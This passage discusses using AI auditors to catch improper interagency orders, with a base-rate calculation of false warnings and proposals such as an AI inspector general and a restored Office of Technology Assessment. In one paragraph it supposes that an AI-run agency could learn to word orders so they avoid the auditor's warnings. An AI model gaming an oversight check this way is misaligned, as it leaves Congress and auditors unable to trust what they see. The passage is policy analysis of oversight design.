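An AI auditor could look for improper parking of funds by comparing every order between agencies with the later contract. The Lawfare scholars ask whether one AI system could check another without revealing sensitive information, and whether agencies' systems could send congressional committees automatic updates or report misconduct themselves.

Suppose an agency places 100,000 orders a year and 100 of them are improper. An AI auditor that catches 90 percent of the improper orders and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest would produce about 2,090 warnings, only 90 of them correct. If each warning took a person an hour to check, checking them all would be about one full-time job, so even a fairly inaccurate auditor could be worth having.

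The figures assume that the agency does not adapt. An AI-run agency could learn which orders attract warnings and write them differently, and an auditor built on the same model might have the same blind spots. The auditor would also see only the records it received. Rozenshtein proposes an inspector general for AI with clearance to see classified systems, and wants Congress to restore the Office of Technology Assessment, its technical advisory body until 1995. He concedes that agencies might win over their inspector and that better-informed legislators might still defer to the president. Inspectors general work inside the executive branch, and the Lawfare scholars cite the mass dismissal of inspectors general as one reason for concern. GAO would be a safer place for an AI auditor because it reports to Congress.

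OMB could tell agencies to disregard an AI auditor's warnings, as it has done with GAO's findings. To give the warnings more force, Congress could order the Treasury to withhold payment on any flagged order until a person cleared it. In this example, that would delay about 2,000 proper payments a year to stop 90 improper ones.
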